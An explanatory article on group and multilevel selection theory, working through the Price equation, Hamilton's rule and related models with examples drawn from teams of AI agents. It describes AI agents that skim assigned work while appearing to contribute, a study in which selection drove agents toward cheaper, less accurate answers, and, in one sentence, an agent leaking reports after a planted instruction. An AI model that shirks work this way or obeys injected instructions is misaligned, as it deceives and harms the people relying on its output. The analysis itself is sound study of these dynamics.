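# Group selection in populations of AI agents: when a group acts as one organism and when its members defect

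## Selection within and between groups, and what a population of AI agents is

Group selection is natural selection through differences between groups. When some groups leave more descendants than others, the traits common in those groups become more common in the whole population. Multilevel selection theory treats evolution as the sum of this process and ordinary selection among individuals. Biologists developed it to explain why animals, and even cells, sometimes help their neighbours when doing so makes the helpers less likely to survive or reproduce. The theory does not require genes or bodies, and researchers have begun to apply it to populations of AI agents, which people copy, replace and retrain.

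Suppose a hundred AI agents split a thousand company reports, ten each, and merge their findings into one survey. One agent skims its reports and uses a tenth of the computing time its teammates use. The gaps it leaves make the survey slightly worse, which hurts all hundred agents about equally. A month later, the operator sets up another hundred agents for a similar job. Will skimming be more common in the second group than in the first?

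### Agents, instances and teams

The agents in this example are programs built around a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce text and operate software tools. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Instances with identical weights can behave differently because each has its own prompt (written instructions about its role and task) and its own context (the text in front of it as it works, including messages from tools and other agents). The context is normally lost when the instance stops, but some systems add a memory, which consists of notes that one instance stores and later instances read.

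A team is a group of agents working on one task. Often a lead agent splits up the work and starts the others, as in the system that The Decoder described in *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. The benchmark paper *SwarmBench* (2026) calls the lead agent an orchestrator and notes that the sub-agents it creates can differ in role, tools, context and underlying model. A team can realistically have a hundred agents. Moonshot AI launched the Agent Swarm mode of its assistant Kimi with up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel, and the limit on Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page is now 300.

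In evolutionary terms, a group is a set of individuals whose behaviour affects one another's reproduction. Here, an agent reproduces when something that shaped its behaviour (its prompt, weights or memory) goes on to shape a later agent. A team of agents is therefore not automatically a group in this sense, because many teams do their job and disappear without anyone copying anything from them.

### Three requirements

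In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) drew from Darwin's argument three conditions for evolution by selection: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. While all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin stressed that these conditions assume little. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, the individuals need not be short of any resource, and the "individuals" can themselves be whole populations.

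Language-model agents can meet the requirements, and they did in an experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, which ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. In one version of the market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (the fragments of text by which providers bill for output). New agents with reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. Late prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Over ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160 and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

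Selection caused the decline, not the rewording step alone. The model that ran the agents also did the rewording, and it could have tended towards brevity. But in a neutral condition, where agents were removed and copied at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. That change was too noisy to be statistically significant, but if the rewording had any bias, it was towards more careful work. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none can have been cutting corners in order to survive.

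The agents in that market never worked together, though, so their prompts evolved at one level only. The hundred readers add a second.

### Cooperators, defectors and two levels of selection

A cooperator gives up an amount *c* to provide its group with a total benefit *b*. A defector gives up nothing but still takes its share of the benefit. For example, suppose there are two groups of ten, and every member would leave 10 copies of itself if no one cooperated. Each cooperator gives up 1 copy (*c* = 1) to create 5 extra copies (*b* = 5), which all ten members share equally, so the cooperator gets back only half of the copy it gave up.

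| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Copies per defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Cooperators after | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. Within each group, a defector leaves one more copy than a cooperator does, which is within-group selection. But the group with more cooperators contributes 132 members to the next generation and the other only 108, which is between-group selection, and with these numbers it is the stronger force. If the groups were alike, with five cooperators in each, the cooperators' share would drop from 50% to 47.9%, because the groups would contribute equally and only within-group selection would affect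 the share.

Defection here is an effect on reproduction and implies no motive, so it differs from both error and the pursuit of a bad goal. An agent that misreads a table and reports a wrong figure harms its team but gains nothing, so selection does not favour the mistake. An agent might also pursue a bad goal, such as leaking the reports to a competitor because someone planted an instruction in its context. That may be much worse than skimming, but it will not spread by selection unless leaking somehow gets the agent copied more often than its teammates.

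Behaviour that looks like a slip can also turn out to be defection. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. One model, Qwen3-235B, typically paid 2 in every round except the last, when it paid nothing. It skipped that payment as often when the group needed it as when the group did not, which looks more like a habit tied to the round number than like calculation. Even so, a player who pays less than the others in its group has a higher expected payoff than they do. Huynh and colleagues put the measured payoffs into a mathematical model in which agents imitate higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B,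 and at a 90% risk of catastrophe groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the choice among models was random.

In a population of thirty agents who met in randomly drawn groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed its exact share. The same lapse therefore helped in one population and hurt in the other. The result covers five models and one game, and the winners changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed a candidate.

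### From "the good of the group" to Williams's rule

Darwin wrote in 1871 that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others of his tribe but give one tribe an immense advantage over another, as the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson point out in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008). Many later biologists remembered only the advantage to the tribe. A standard ecology textbook of 1949, by W. C. Allee and colleagues, treated harmonious adjustment among living things as a basic principle of nature. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their food. He knew that this required selection among groups and that selection within groups would often oppose it, but he assumed that selection among groups would usually be stronger.

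George C. Williams attacked this way of thinking in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He made two claims that readers have tended to merge, and *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (Wilson, 2024) separates them. The theoretical claim, which Wilson calls Williams's rule, is that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. In cancer, the standard example, cells that divide faster than their neighbours outcompete them inside the body but die when it dies. The empirical claim is that selection among groups is almost always too weak to matter. For decades most evolutionary biologists accepted both claims and explained apparent sacrifice in other ways, such as kin selection (help for relatives who carry the same genes) or the expectation of a favour in return.

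The rule has lasted, but Wilson says the empirical claim has held up less well. He is hardly neutral, having argued for group selection since the 1970s, though Williams also came to accept it in particular cases, including the evolution of milder disease organisms.

Early pessimism about group selection came partly from older models, which needed small groups that stayed isolated for generations and often went extinct. Few natural populations look like that. Wilson's model, published in 1975 and reprinted in his thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), needed only temporary groups. Caterpillars, for example, live on one or a few plants, so they feed, compete and escape predators in small sets, which Wilson called trait-groups. The survivors become butterflies, which mix over whole fields and settle again. Suppose some animals give alarm calls. Silent members fare better than callers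 within every trait-group, but trait-groups with many callers lose fewer members to predators, so callers can increase in the mixed population. Mixing is essential because the silent type would take over every group if the groups stayed apart for good.

Which traits can spread depends on how the types are distributed among trait-groups. If every trait-group has the same composition, a trait spreads only when it helps its bearer more than it helps each neighbour. If the types are sorted by chance alone, any trait that leaves its bearer better off in absolute terms can spread, even if the neighbours gain more. A trait that leaves its bearer worse off in absolute terms can spread only if cooperators cluster together more than they would by chance. Wilson acknowledged that the model could not explain any trait that kin selection could not also explain, though it widened the range of situations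 in which such traits evolve.

The argument then moved to what counts as group selection. Wilson and Sober (1994), in *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences*, held that critics had focused on genes, which are what gets copied, when the question was whether groups could be "vehicles" of selection, as organisms are. They also described the "averaging fallacy", which Wilson (2017) explains at length in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*. In the table above, cooperators do worse than defectors within each group, but averaged over both groups, a cooperator leaves 12.4 copies and a defector 11.6. The fallacy is to conclude from these averages, which are correct, that cooperation benefits the individual and that groups play no part. W. D. Hamilton, who founded the theory of kin selection, conceded this point about his own theory in 1975,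 and most specialists now regard kin selection and multilevel selection as two ways of describing the same evolutionary change.

By the time of the Wilson and Wilson review there was also experimental evidence. Some strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* produce a polymer that holds a floating mat together and keeps the cells near oxygen. Making the polymer uses up resources, so cells that don't make it multiply faster inside the mat, until the mat deteriorates and sinks. The producers persist because mats compete with other mats. The review summarizes the theory in two sentences: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." It also distinguishes the spread of a cooperative trait from the formation of a superorganism, a group with the kind of functional unity that a body has. A single cooperative trait can spread even though it loses inside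 every group, but a superorganism requires much more than one trait.

### Copied singly or together

What happens to the skimmer depends on whether agents are copied, replaced or retrained one at a time or as a unit.

If the operator deletes the team after the survey and starts the next one from the same weights and prompts, nothing the agents did carries over, and skimming will be about as common as before. If the operator instead ranks the hundred agents by reports finished per unit of computing and gives the low scorers the prompts of the high scorers, the skimmer's prompt spreads through the team and the surveys get worse. The operator could also run many teams, judge only the finished surveys, and copy each member of the best team once. The skimmer then cannot leave more copies than its teammates, and its team tends to lose to teams without one. This rewards cooperation only within a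 team. Wilson compares it to a Monopoly tournament with a prize for the team that builds the most houses, where players help their own side and have no reason to help another.

Retraining can also act on the whole group or on one member. When all hundred instances share one set of weights, a single update changes all of them. But an operator can also train one member by itself. Moonshot, for example, trains Kimi's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, while keeping the sub-agents' weights fixed (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 2026).

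Some arrangements fall in between. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each run an assistant, with less successful users imitating more successful ones. They copy a single assistant's set-up, but that assistant's success depended partly on the group it was in. Selection therefore acts both within and between groups, as it does on Wilson's caterpillars, and which level has the stronger effect depends on how much the groups differ.

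## How much groups must differ for cooperation to spread

How much groups must differ depends on how much cooperating harms an agent and how much it helps the agent's group. The exact condition follows from an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972.

### The Price equation

Price's equation tracks the average of any measurable trait from one generation to the next. Let *x* be an individual's value for the trait and *w* the number of copies the individual leaves. Then:

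average *w* × change in average *x* = Cov(*w*, *x*) + average of (*w* × Δ*x*)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer. Δ*x* is the difference between a parent and its copies, so the last term covers imperfect inheritance, such as the rewording of prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment. The equation follows from the arithmetic of averages and assumes nothing about genes, so it holds for any population in which copies can be traced to their parents. For simplicity, suppose that copies are exact, which makes the last term zero.

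When individuals live in groups, the covariance splits into two parts. The between-group part is the covariance between a group's average trait and its average output. The within-group part is the covariance inside each group, averaged over all groups. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, formally defines group selection as the between-group part.

To apply this to cooperation, set *x* to 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group. Each cooperator creates a benefit *b* that the whole group shares equally, so every member receives *b* × *p*, and an individual leaves this many copies:

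*w* = base + *b* × *p* − *c* × *x*

The average member of a group therefore leaves base + (*b* − *c*)*p* copies. Groups with more cooperators do better as long as *b* is greater than *c*, and the between-group covariance is (*b* − *c*)V_B, where V_B is the variance of *p* between groups. Inside a group, all members receive the same benefit and cooperators are worse off by *c*. The covariance there is −*c* × *p*(1 − *p*). Its average over all groups is −*c*V_W, where V_W, the average variance within groups, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding the two parts gives:

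average *w* × change in the cooperators' share = (*b* − *c*)V_B − *c*V_W

The right-hand side can also be written as *b*V_B − *c*(V_B + V_W). Dividing by the total variance shows that cooperation spreads exactly when

*bF* > *c*

where *F* is the between-group share of the variance, V_B / (V_B + V_W). If all groups have the same composition, *F* is 0 and cooperation cannot spread at any price. If every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, as groups of clones do, *F* is 1 and cooperation spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*. The derivation assumes groups of equal size and a benefit that grows in equal steps, so that the eighth cooperator adds as much as the first.

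### Three cases

The first row of the table below is the earlier example of two groups of ten. The other rows keep the base of 10 copies, the cost of 1 and the overall share of 50% cooperators, but change the benefit. The last row also changes the make-up of the groups.

| Cooperators in the two groups | *b* | V_B | V_W | *F* | *bF* | Overall share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 51.7% |
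| 80% and 20% | 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 49.3% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 49.4% |

In the first row, each group's share differs from the overall 50% by 0.3, so V_B is 0.3² = 0.09. V_W is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The right-hand side of the equation is 4 × 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.20. The average individual leaves 12 copies, so the cooperators' share rises by 0.20 / 12, or 1.7 percentage points, which matches the earlier count of copies. The numbers come from Wilson (1989), in *Levels of Selection*. Wilson used groups of 100 and gave the benefit only to the other members, which makes the final share 51.6%.

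With the same groups and a benefit of 2, the cooperators' share falls. The break-even benefit is *c* / *F*, which is about 2.8 here. The groups in the third row differ much more, but cooperation produces so little benefit that it still doesn't spread.

When a trait loses inside every group but gains overall, people sometimes compare the reversal to a well-known case of Simpson's paradox, which Gardner considers a poor analogy. Women were less likely than men to get into graduate school at Berkeley overall, but not within individual departments, because women tended to apply to more selective departments. Their applications didn't make those departments selective, whereas groups of cooperators do well because their members cooperate.

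### Why the variance between groups need not be the larger one

Whether cooperation spreads depends on its costs and benefits as well as on how much groups differ. The variance between groups is multiplied by *b* − *c* and the variance within groups by *c*, so the outcome depends on which variance is larger only when these multipliers are equal, at *b* = 2*c*. Cooperators can gain with most of the variance inside groups when cooperation returns five times its cost, as in the first row, and can lose with most of the variance between groups when it returns only 1.2 times its cost. A common informal argument against group selection leaves out these multipliers. Discover's *selection on many levels*, for instance, says biologists turned to other theories partly because groups in most populations differ far less from one another than their members do, and because the response to selection is proportional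 to variation. Both statements are reasonable, but they don't show that selection inside groups must be stronger.

Wilson made no such comparison in the 1975 paper that revived the subject. In that paper's notation, a trait changes its bearer's own output by *f_d* and the output of each other member by *f_r*, and it spreads when

*f_d* > *f_r* × (1 + *T*)

where *T* depends on how the types are distributed among groups of *n* members. Wilson gave three values for *T*: 0 when all groups are alike, −1 when chance alone sorts the types, and −*n* when the types never mix. In general, *T* works out to −*n* × *F*. A cooperator changes its own output by *b*/*n* − *c*, since it gets back its share of what it creates, and changes each neighbour's by *b*/*n*. With these values, the inequality reduces to *bF* > *c*. The 1975 condition is therefore the same as the one that follows from Price's equation,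 although Wilson reached it by directly comparing the average output of the two types.

### Groups that form at random

If groups of *n* form by chance from a large population in which a fraction *q* cooperates, the share of cooperators varies between groups with variance *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. The total variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so *F* = 1/*n*. Cooperation then spreads only if *b*/*n* is greater than *c*, where *b*/*n* is what a cooperator gets back from its own contribution. As in Wilson's model, the benefit it gives to others does not affect whether cooperation spreads.

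This condition is hard to meet in large groups. If an operator drew teams of a hundred report readers at random from a mixed pool, then copied agents according to how they had fared, a careful reader's work would have to be worth more than a hundred times what that reader gave up to do it.

A cooperator can still gain in absolute terms while doing worse than its partner. *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2002) illustrates this with a tandem bicycle race. Two riders split a prize of $20 if they finish in time. Either can buy special shoes for $1, and each pair of shoes raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If only one rider buys them, that rider can expect $4 and the partner $5. If neither does, they win nothing, and if both do, they get $9 each. Whatever the partner does, buying the shoes leaves a rider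 $4 better off. If riders reproduced according to their winnings, those with shoes would take over even if riders were paired at random.

Biologists call such behaviour weak altruism. Strong altruism leaves the helper worse off in absolute terms, as in the standard one-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove a general version of this result, which Matessi and Jayakar had investigated in 1976. Under random grouping, cooperators take over if the last individual to join a group would always do better as a cooperator, whatever the mix of the others, and defectors take over if it would always do better as a defector. This holds even when benefits do not grow in equal steps. Some biologists call only the strong kind altruism, so biologists who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether altruism evolved.

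### Why one good generation is not enough

The rise from 50% to 51.7% could easily be temporary. Suppose the two groups stay apart and keep growing by the same formula. The more cooperative group outgrows the other, and the overall share of cooperators climbs for eight generations, to 59%. Then it falls, and by the eighteenth generation it is below 50% again. Defectors have been gaining all along in the group that began with 80% cooperators, and because almost everyone now lives there, selection has hardly any difference between groups to act on.

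Mixing everyone and forming new groups of ten at random is no better. *F* drops from 0.36 to 0.1, *bF* is only 0.5, and the share falls to 50.6% in the next generation and 49.6% in the one after. For cooperation to keep spreading, something has to keep making the groups different. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith make the general point that the payoffs and the present make-up of the groups are enough to calculate the next generation, but predicting any later one also requires knowing the rule by which groups form.

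The simplest way for groups to differ enough is for cooperators to find one another. Groups can also differ enough if each is founded by a few individuals, even if those founders don't choose their partners. Wilson described insects whose females settle at random, a few to a site, and lay many eggs there. The larvae mix freely in a large group. If each larva resembles its mother, the variance between sites depends on the number of mothers, not the number of larvae. With *k* founders, *F* is 1/*k*. At *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, cooperation can spread if each group has at most four founders.

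Groups also come to differ by chance over the generations if they are small and few members move between them. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) models a population in which groups produce new groups in proportion to their average output, and members reproduce within their group in proportion to their own output. A random fraction of the members then moves to other groups. When selection is weak and groups are large, *F* settles at about 1/(1 + 2*M*), where *M* is the number of migrants per group per generation. One migrant gives an *F* of a third, two give a fifth and ten give about a twentieth. Altruism with a benefit of five times its cost could therefore spread only if each group had fewer than two migrants per generation, whatever its size. Results like these led many biologists to conclude that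 even modest migration would prevent altruism from spreading.

The way successful groups form new ones also matters. In most early models, members of the successful groups mixed before forming the next groups, which is called a migrant pool. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) reviews laboratory experiments on group selection, including Michael Wade's pioneering work on flour beetles in the 1970s. Wade used a propagule pool, in which each surviving group founds its own daughter groups, so differences between groups can build up over generations. All the experiments in the review found a response to group selection, often far larger than the classical models had suggested, and the propagule pool is one likely reason.

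### Groups that split

In a model that Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published in 2006, the splitting of groups keeps them different. The population consists of *m* groups, each with at most *n* members. Members meet in pairs, and a cooperator pays *c* to give its partner *b*. Those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size, usually a random member dies. Occasionally, though, the group splits in two, with members going to one side or the other at random, and some other group, also random, disappears. Nobody selects groups directly. Groups with more cooperators simply grow faster and so split more often. Selection favours cooperation if

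*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over the whole population than those of an individual whose behaviour made no difference. With ten groups of at most ten members, the benefit *b* must be more than twice the cost *c*. With a hundred such groups, it need only be more than 1.1 times *c*. If individuals were grouped randomly in tens, *b* would have to be more than ten times *c*.

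The rule is much easier to satisfy because groups rarely split. Between splits, chance has time to make each group all cooperators or all defectors, so *F* stays close to 1. For cooperators to take over, one cooperator's lineage first has to fill its own group, taking roughly *n* places at a disadvantage of about *c*. All-cooperator groups then have to replace the other groups, taking roughly *m* places at an advantage of *b* − *c*. Setting *m*(*b* − *c*) greater than *nc* gives the rule.

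Besides rare splitting, the derivation assumes weak selection (payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction), many groups and no migration. If groups split often, many do so while they still contain both cooperators and defectors, and each migrant can bring defection into a group that was free of it. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, this model and others like it also assume that all groups compete equally intensely with all others. If a group that split mainly displaced neighbours that had recently split from the same parent, cooperative groups would largely replace one another and lose much of their advantage. The formula is therefore best read as a favourable case. It shows that a low ratio of benefit to cost can be enough for cooperation to spread, but populations with migration or local competition will need a higher one.

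### Whether group selection and kin selection are the same theory

Kin-selection theorists responded to Traulsen and Nowak with a model in which the same kind of population structure favours help among relatives. Such exchanges are common in the field, and the algebra shows why they are possible.

Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin-selection theory, is that helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. Relatedness measures how much more alike they are in the inherited trait than two individuals drawn at random from the population. In the model above, *F* is this kind of measure. It is the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group minus the average share in a defector's group. In the first row of the table, those shares are 68% and 32%, which gives an *F* of 0.36. The condition *bF* > *c* is therefore Hamilton's rule,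 with the helper counted among those it helps.

Counting only the other members changes each term but not the result. Relatedness to the others is (*nF* − 1)/(*n* − 1), or about 0.29 for the groups of ten. The others receive 4.5 of the 5 extra copies, and the helper's net loss is 0.5. Cooperation spreads because 0.29 × 4.5 is about 1.3, which is more than 0.5. In random groups, relatedness to the others is zero, so cooperation can spread only if the helper has no net loss, as in the bicycle race.

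The translation works in general for models of this kind. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith describe each situation in two ways. One gives the output of each type of individual in each kind of group, and the other gives the total output of each kind of group and the fraction that goes to cooperators. Either set of numbers can be calculated from the other, so both lead to the same prediction for every generation. They recommend switching between the two because each makes some facts easier to see. The last-member test, for example, is simplest with the output of individuals.

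Most researchers think the theories of kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent, but a growing number disagree, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016). *Price's equation made clear* (2020) concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing". Wilson, who was on the other side of the old dispute, also accepts equivalence in *Master Class*, a conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

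Still, each camp has tended to treat the other's theory as a special case of its own. Wilson argued in 1989 that kin selection depends on selection between groups. Suppose five of ten siblings carry a gene that makes them help the others. Each non-carrier receives help from five siblings and loses nothing, while each helper receives help from four and loses *c*. Helpers do worse in this family, as they do in any other mixed group, even though all ten are full siblings. The gene spreads only because families with more helpers raise more offspring than families with fewer.

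Gardner accepts that both methods give the same total but denies that kin selection is a kind of group selection. Gardner's counterexample is a wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the siblings compete for food. Kin selection can act on how they treat each other. But sons and daughters contribute differently to future generations, so the success of each must be measured against others of its own sex, and in general the pair may have no meaningful total success. When a group contains such different classes of individuals, selection between whole groups may be impossible to calculate. A team of AI agents with one lead and many sub-agents could raise the same difficulty if operators copied leads and sub-agents by different rules.

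Kramer and Meunier add that the group form of the equation requires every individual to belong to exactly one group. The kin form is arguably more general because it doesn't have this requirement.

The two theories can also lead people into different mistakes. Kramer and Meunier point out that altruism is a losing strategy even among close relatives if they don't share the altruistic trait, so it is a mistake to conclude from kin selection that family ties matter in themselves. Ancestry is just the most common reason for sharing the trait. Goodnight lists other things that can make the members of a group alike, including culture, enforced conformity, and shared diseases and symbionts. Group selection can lead people to think that anything good for the group will evolve, which was Wynne-Edwards's mistake.

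Both theories therefore give the same answer about whether a cooperative trait will spread, as long as both describe the population correctly. The remaining dispute is mostly about causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies and argues that the controversy persists largely because researchers ask different questions in similar words. Some want to know how a trait's frequency changes, and others want to know at which level an adaptation exists. Getting the same total from both theories does not settle either question, and a between-group term in Price's equation does not by itself prove that selection acted on groups.

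### Objections to splitting selection this way

Suppose a hundred teams contain fast and slow agents, fast agents leave more copies, and no agent's speed affects the others. Some teams will have more fast agents by chance, and these teams will leave more copies on average. The between-group term in the Price equation is then positive, but only as a by-product of selection among individuals, since an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves.

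Critics of the Price partition therefore often prefer contextual analysis, a statistical method that estimates how an individual's output depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. Goodnight credits the idea to Heisler and Damuth, who proposed in 1987 that a study of selection could include traits measured on groups. In the example of the fast agents, contextual analysis correctly finds no group effect. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses it instead of Price's equation for this reason. The study counts as group selection only the part of a male's success explained by the average aggression around him, after accounting for his own aggression.

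Contextual analysis also gives an awkward result when every group must leave the same number of copies and members compete for these places. An operator creates this situation by replacing the worst agents in each team with copies of the best from the same team. Price's between-group term is then zero, because no group can leave more copies than another. Contextual analysis finds selection at both levels, because a good agent does less well among other good agents, and the two effects cancel out when whole groups are compared. Whether that counts as group selection is partly a matter of definition. Gardner defended the Price approach in a follow-up article, and Martins and Nomura hold that the choice should depend on what causes the differences in output.

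Price's method and contextual analysis predict the same spread of cooperation. In the first row of the table, Price's method gives 0.36 for selection between groups and −0.16 for selection within them. Contextual analysis gives 0.45 for the effect of the group and −0.25 for the effect of the individual's own behaviour. Both pairs add up to 0.20.

The assumption that benefits grow in equal steps matters more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose some players use tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's last move, while the rest always defect. After ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players have 30 points each, and two defectors have 10 each. In a mixed pair, the defector has 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If pairs form at random,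 *F* is always one-half. Yet tit for tat dies out when fewer than about 6% of players use it and takes over when more do. Because the benefit of cooperating depends on how common it already is, no single threshold for *F* can predict whether it will spread.

Schonmann and colleagues extended the idea to large groups. In their model, cooperators contribute in the first round and keep contributing only if at least a fraction *c*/*b* of the group contributed in the previous round. Defectors always do better than the cooperators in their own group. If the benefit is three times the cost and there is only one round, cooperators need an *F* of at least 0.33 to spread when rare. Under their formula for weak selection, this threshold drops to about 0.18 with ten rounds, 0.11 with a hundred and 0.07 with a thousand. With a thousand rounds, cooperators can spread even with about six migrants per group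 per generation, compared with one migrant when there is a single round.

This happens because, even when cooperators are rare overall, a few groups happen to contain many members of one cooperator's family. Cooperators in those groups benefit round after round. In the other groups, cooperators stop after one round and lose only what they contributed in it. Schonmann and colleagues argue that animals living in groups may hunt together or share food hundreds or thousands of times in a lifetime, so the one-round game that most of the literature analyses may be the less realistic one. The result depends on cooperators noticing failure and giving up quickly. If they keep contributing regardless, groups must differ as much as in the one-round game for cooperation to spread.

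Defenders of the simple rule usually reply that it holds for any pattern of benefits if *b* and *c* are defined more generally. Kramer and Meunier explain that general versions of Hamilton's rule treat *b* and *c* as statistical averages, calculated from the whole population, of how an individual's output varies with its own behaviour and that of its partners. But these averages change as cooperation becomes more or less common, so they describe a generation accurately without showing where the population will end up. Predicting this requires knowing the actual payoffs and how groups form.

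A related objection concerns inheritance. The derivation treats a group as the sum of its members' traits, but some of the experiments that Goodnight reviews suggest that this is incomplete. In one, Goodnight kept communities of two flour beetle species and selected whole communities for a higher or lower population size or emigration rate in one of the species. The communities responded, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when Goodnight separated the species. Pairing a selected strain with an unselected strain of the other species restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size, which evidently depended on the particular strains that had evolved together.

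Gardner argues that in such cases each individual can still be given a score for a trait that only the group shows. Cattle breeders similarly rate a bull for milk yield, because he carries genes that affect how much milk his daughters give. The score covers only the part of a trait that is a sum of separate contributions. Gardner counts effects that depend on particular combinations of genes as part of the environment. The beetles' response in population size seems to have depended largely on such combinations. Selecting beetles one at a time could not have produced it, since neither species carried the difference alone.

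## When a group can be treated as one organism

Cooperation can spread through a population even while defectors do better than cooperators inside every group, as they did in the two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators. If the same thing happened inside a heart, cells that don't pump would outreproduce those that do, and the heart would fill up with cells that don't pump.

A biologist can explain why hawks have sharp eyes by asking what helps a hawk reproduce, ignoring competition among its cells. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen gave the first mathematical answer to whether someone can similarly predict how a group's members will evolve by asking only what helps the group. They distinguish group selection, the between-group part of Price's equation, from "group adaptation", a term they reserve for traits that selection shapes as if the group were one agent maximising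 its own reproduction.

### Six links between selection and optimisation

Gardner and Grafen describe a group the way economists describe a decision-maker, by its possible strategies and the quantity it tries to maximise. A group's strategy is its phenotype, meaning all its observable features, including how its members behave. The quantity is its members' average expected reproductive success. A group is optimal if no other possible phenotype would give it a higher value. This description doesn't imply that real groups are optimal.

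Gardner and Grafen then check whether statements about optimal groups match statements about changing gene frequencies. Grafen had already proved that they match for individual organisms, which maximise their inclusive fitness. This is the sum of an individual's effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Whether the statements match for groups depends on what happens inside the group.

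| Link | Members genetically identical | Competition fully repressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, at least one rare new variant could spread | Yes | No | No |
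| V. If groups differ in optimality, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with relative group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| VI. If no gene is changing and no rare variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

When the members of a group are identical, selection inside the group has no inherited differences to act on. When an arrangement fully represses competition, members may differ, but all have the same expected reproductive success. In both cases, the within-group part of Price's equation is zero, and the success of whole groups determines which genes spread. Some members can still end up as sterile workers, because only their expected success has to be equal.

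"No" in the table means that Gardner and Grafen could not prove the link. *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) showed that if selection inside groups acts on any trait, at least one of links I, III and V is false.

The links can fail in the earlier example, where the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1. A group of ten does best when everyone cooperates, and each member then leaves 14 copies. If one member of one such group defects, the group's average falls to 13.6, but the defector leaves 14.5 copies and its type spreads, contrary to link II. If every group has five cooperators and five defectors, all groups are equally suboptimal, yet the cooperators' share drops from 50% to 47.9%, contrary to link III. In the groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, using only the covariance with group success gives a predicted rise of 3 percentage points, but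 the actual rise is 1.7.

Either special condition removes the defector's advantage. If members were identical, the defector's nine groupmates would also be defectors, and all ten would leave only 10 copies each. If the group fully repressed competition, the defector would leave 13.6 copies, like everyone else in its group.

### Why repression is not quite enough

Links IV and VI fail under repression because a better kind of group may require several members to change at once. Suppose every member of every group leaves 14 copies. A new variant would raise this to 20 in any group with at least two carriers but lower it to 13 in a group with only one. While the variant is rare, almost every carrier is the only one in its group, so the variant dies out. If no other rare variant can improve a group, the population is stable but not optimal. Groups of identical members avoid this problem because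 the first group with the variant consists entirely of carriers.

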